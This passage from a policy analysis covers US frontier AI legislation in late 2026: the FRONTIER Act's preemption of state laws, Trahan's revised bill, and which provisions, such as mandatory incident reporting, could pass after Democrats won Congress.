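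Anthropic's approach of going to a judge first would protect better against misuse, and federal judges can act within hours in an emergency. However, a judge would need credible technical evidence at short notice, which is another reason to give the responsible office good staff. Under both proposals, no other federal agency can step in if the Secretary is unwilling to act, a risk that critics of government power may overlook.

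### Federal override of state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this provision targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still enforce general laws, so lawsuits based on consumer protection or public nuisance would probably continue.

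The override would appeal to a company that would otherwise file similar reports in several states. But it would take effect immediately, up to 180 days before the federal reporting channel had to open. If it displaced existing state laws, a developer might not have to report an incident to anyone during those months unless people were in imminent danger.

Federal override of state AI laws faces opposition from both parties. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws in the earlier discussion draft. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House favors override. In February it told Utah's Republican Senate leader that a frontier safety bill by another Utah Republican was "unfixable",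 and the bill died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

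Her approach would keep the state laws in force while the federal office is being set up. But someone would have to decide whether, for example, a state law with a shorter reporting deadline and a smaller fine is more protective than the federal rule, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Developers would also lose much of the uniformity that made them willing to accept a federal law.

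### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so even if all the Democrats agree, they will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

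National Law Review reports divisions over licensing, liability, taxation and whether AI companies should need a federal charter like a bank's. In June, Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 4 December, lawmakers had still not settled on the core of a final bill or on what to do about state laws (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

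Public opinion may help new legislation pass. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A new House caucus on AI safety has leaders from both parties, and Trump's own task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Supporters could also attach a short provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

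Mandatory incident reporting is therefore the provision most likely to pass. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft, and it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model must be. An emergency power could pass if Republicans and developers accept its limits. A binding safety standard is the least likely to pass, because it would divide the parties and the companies, and Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry.

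Democrats can get some information without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request, but from January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas. A committee can use a subpoena to get records and testimony about a model, but it can't order the developer to turn the model off.
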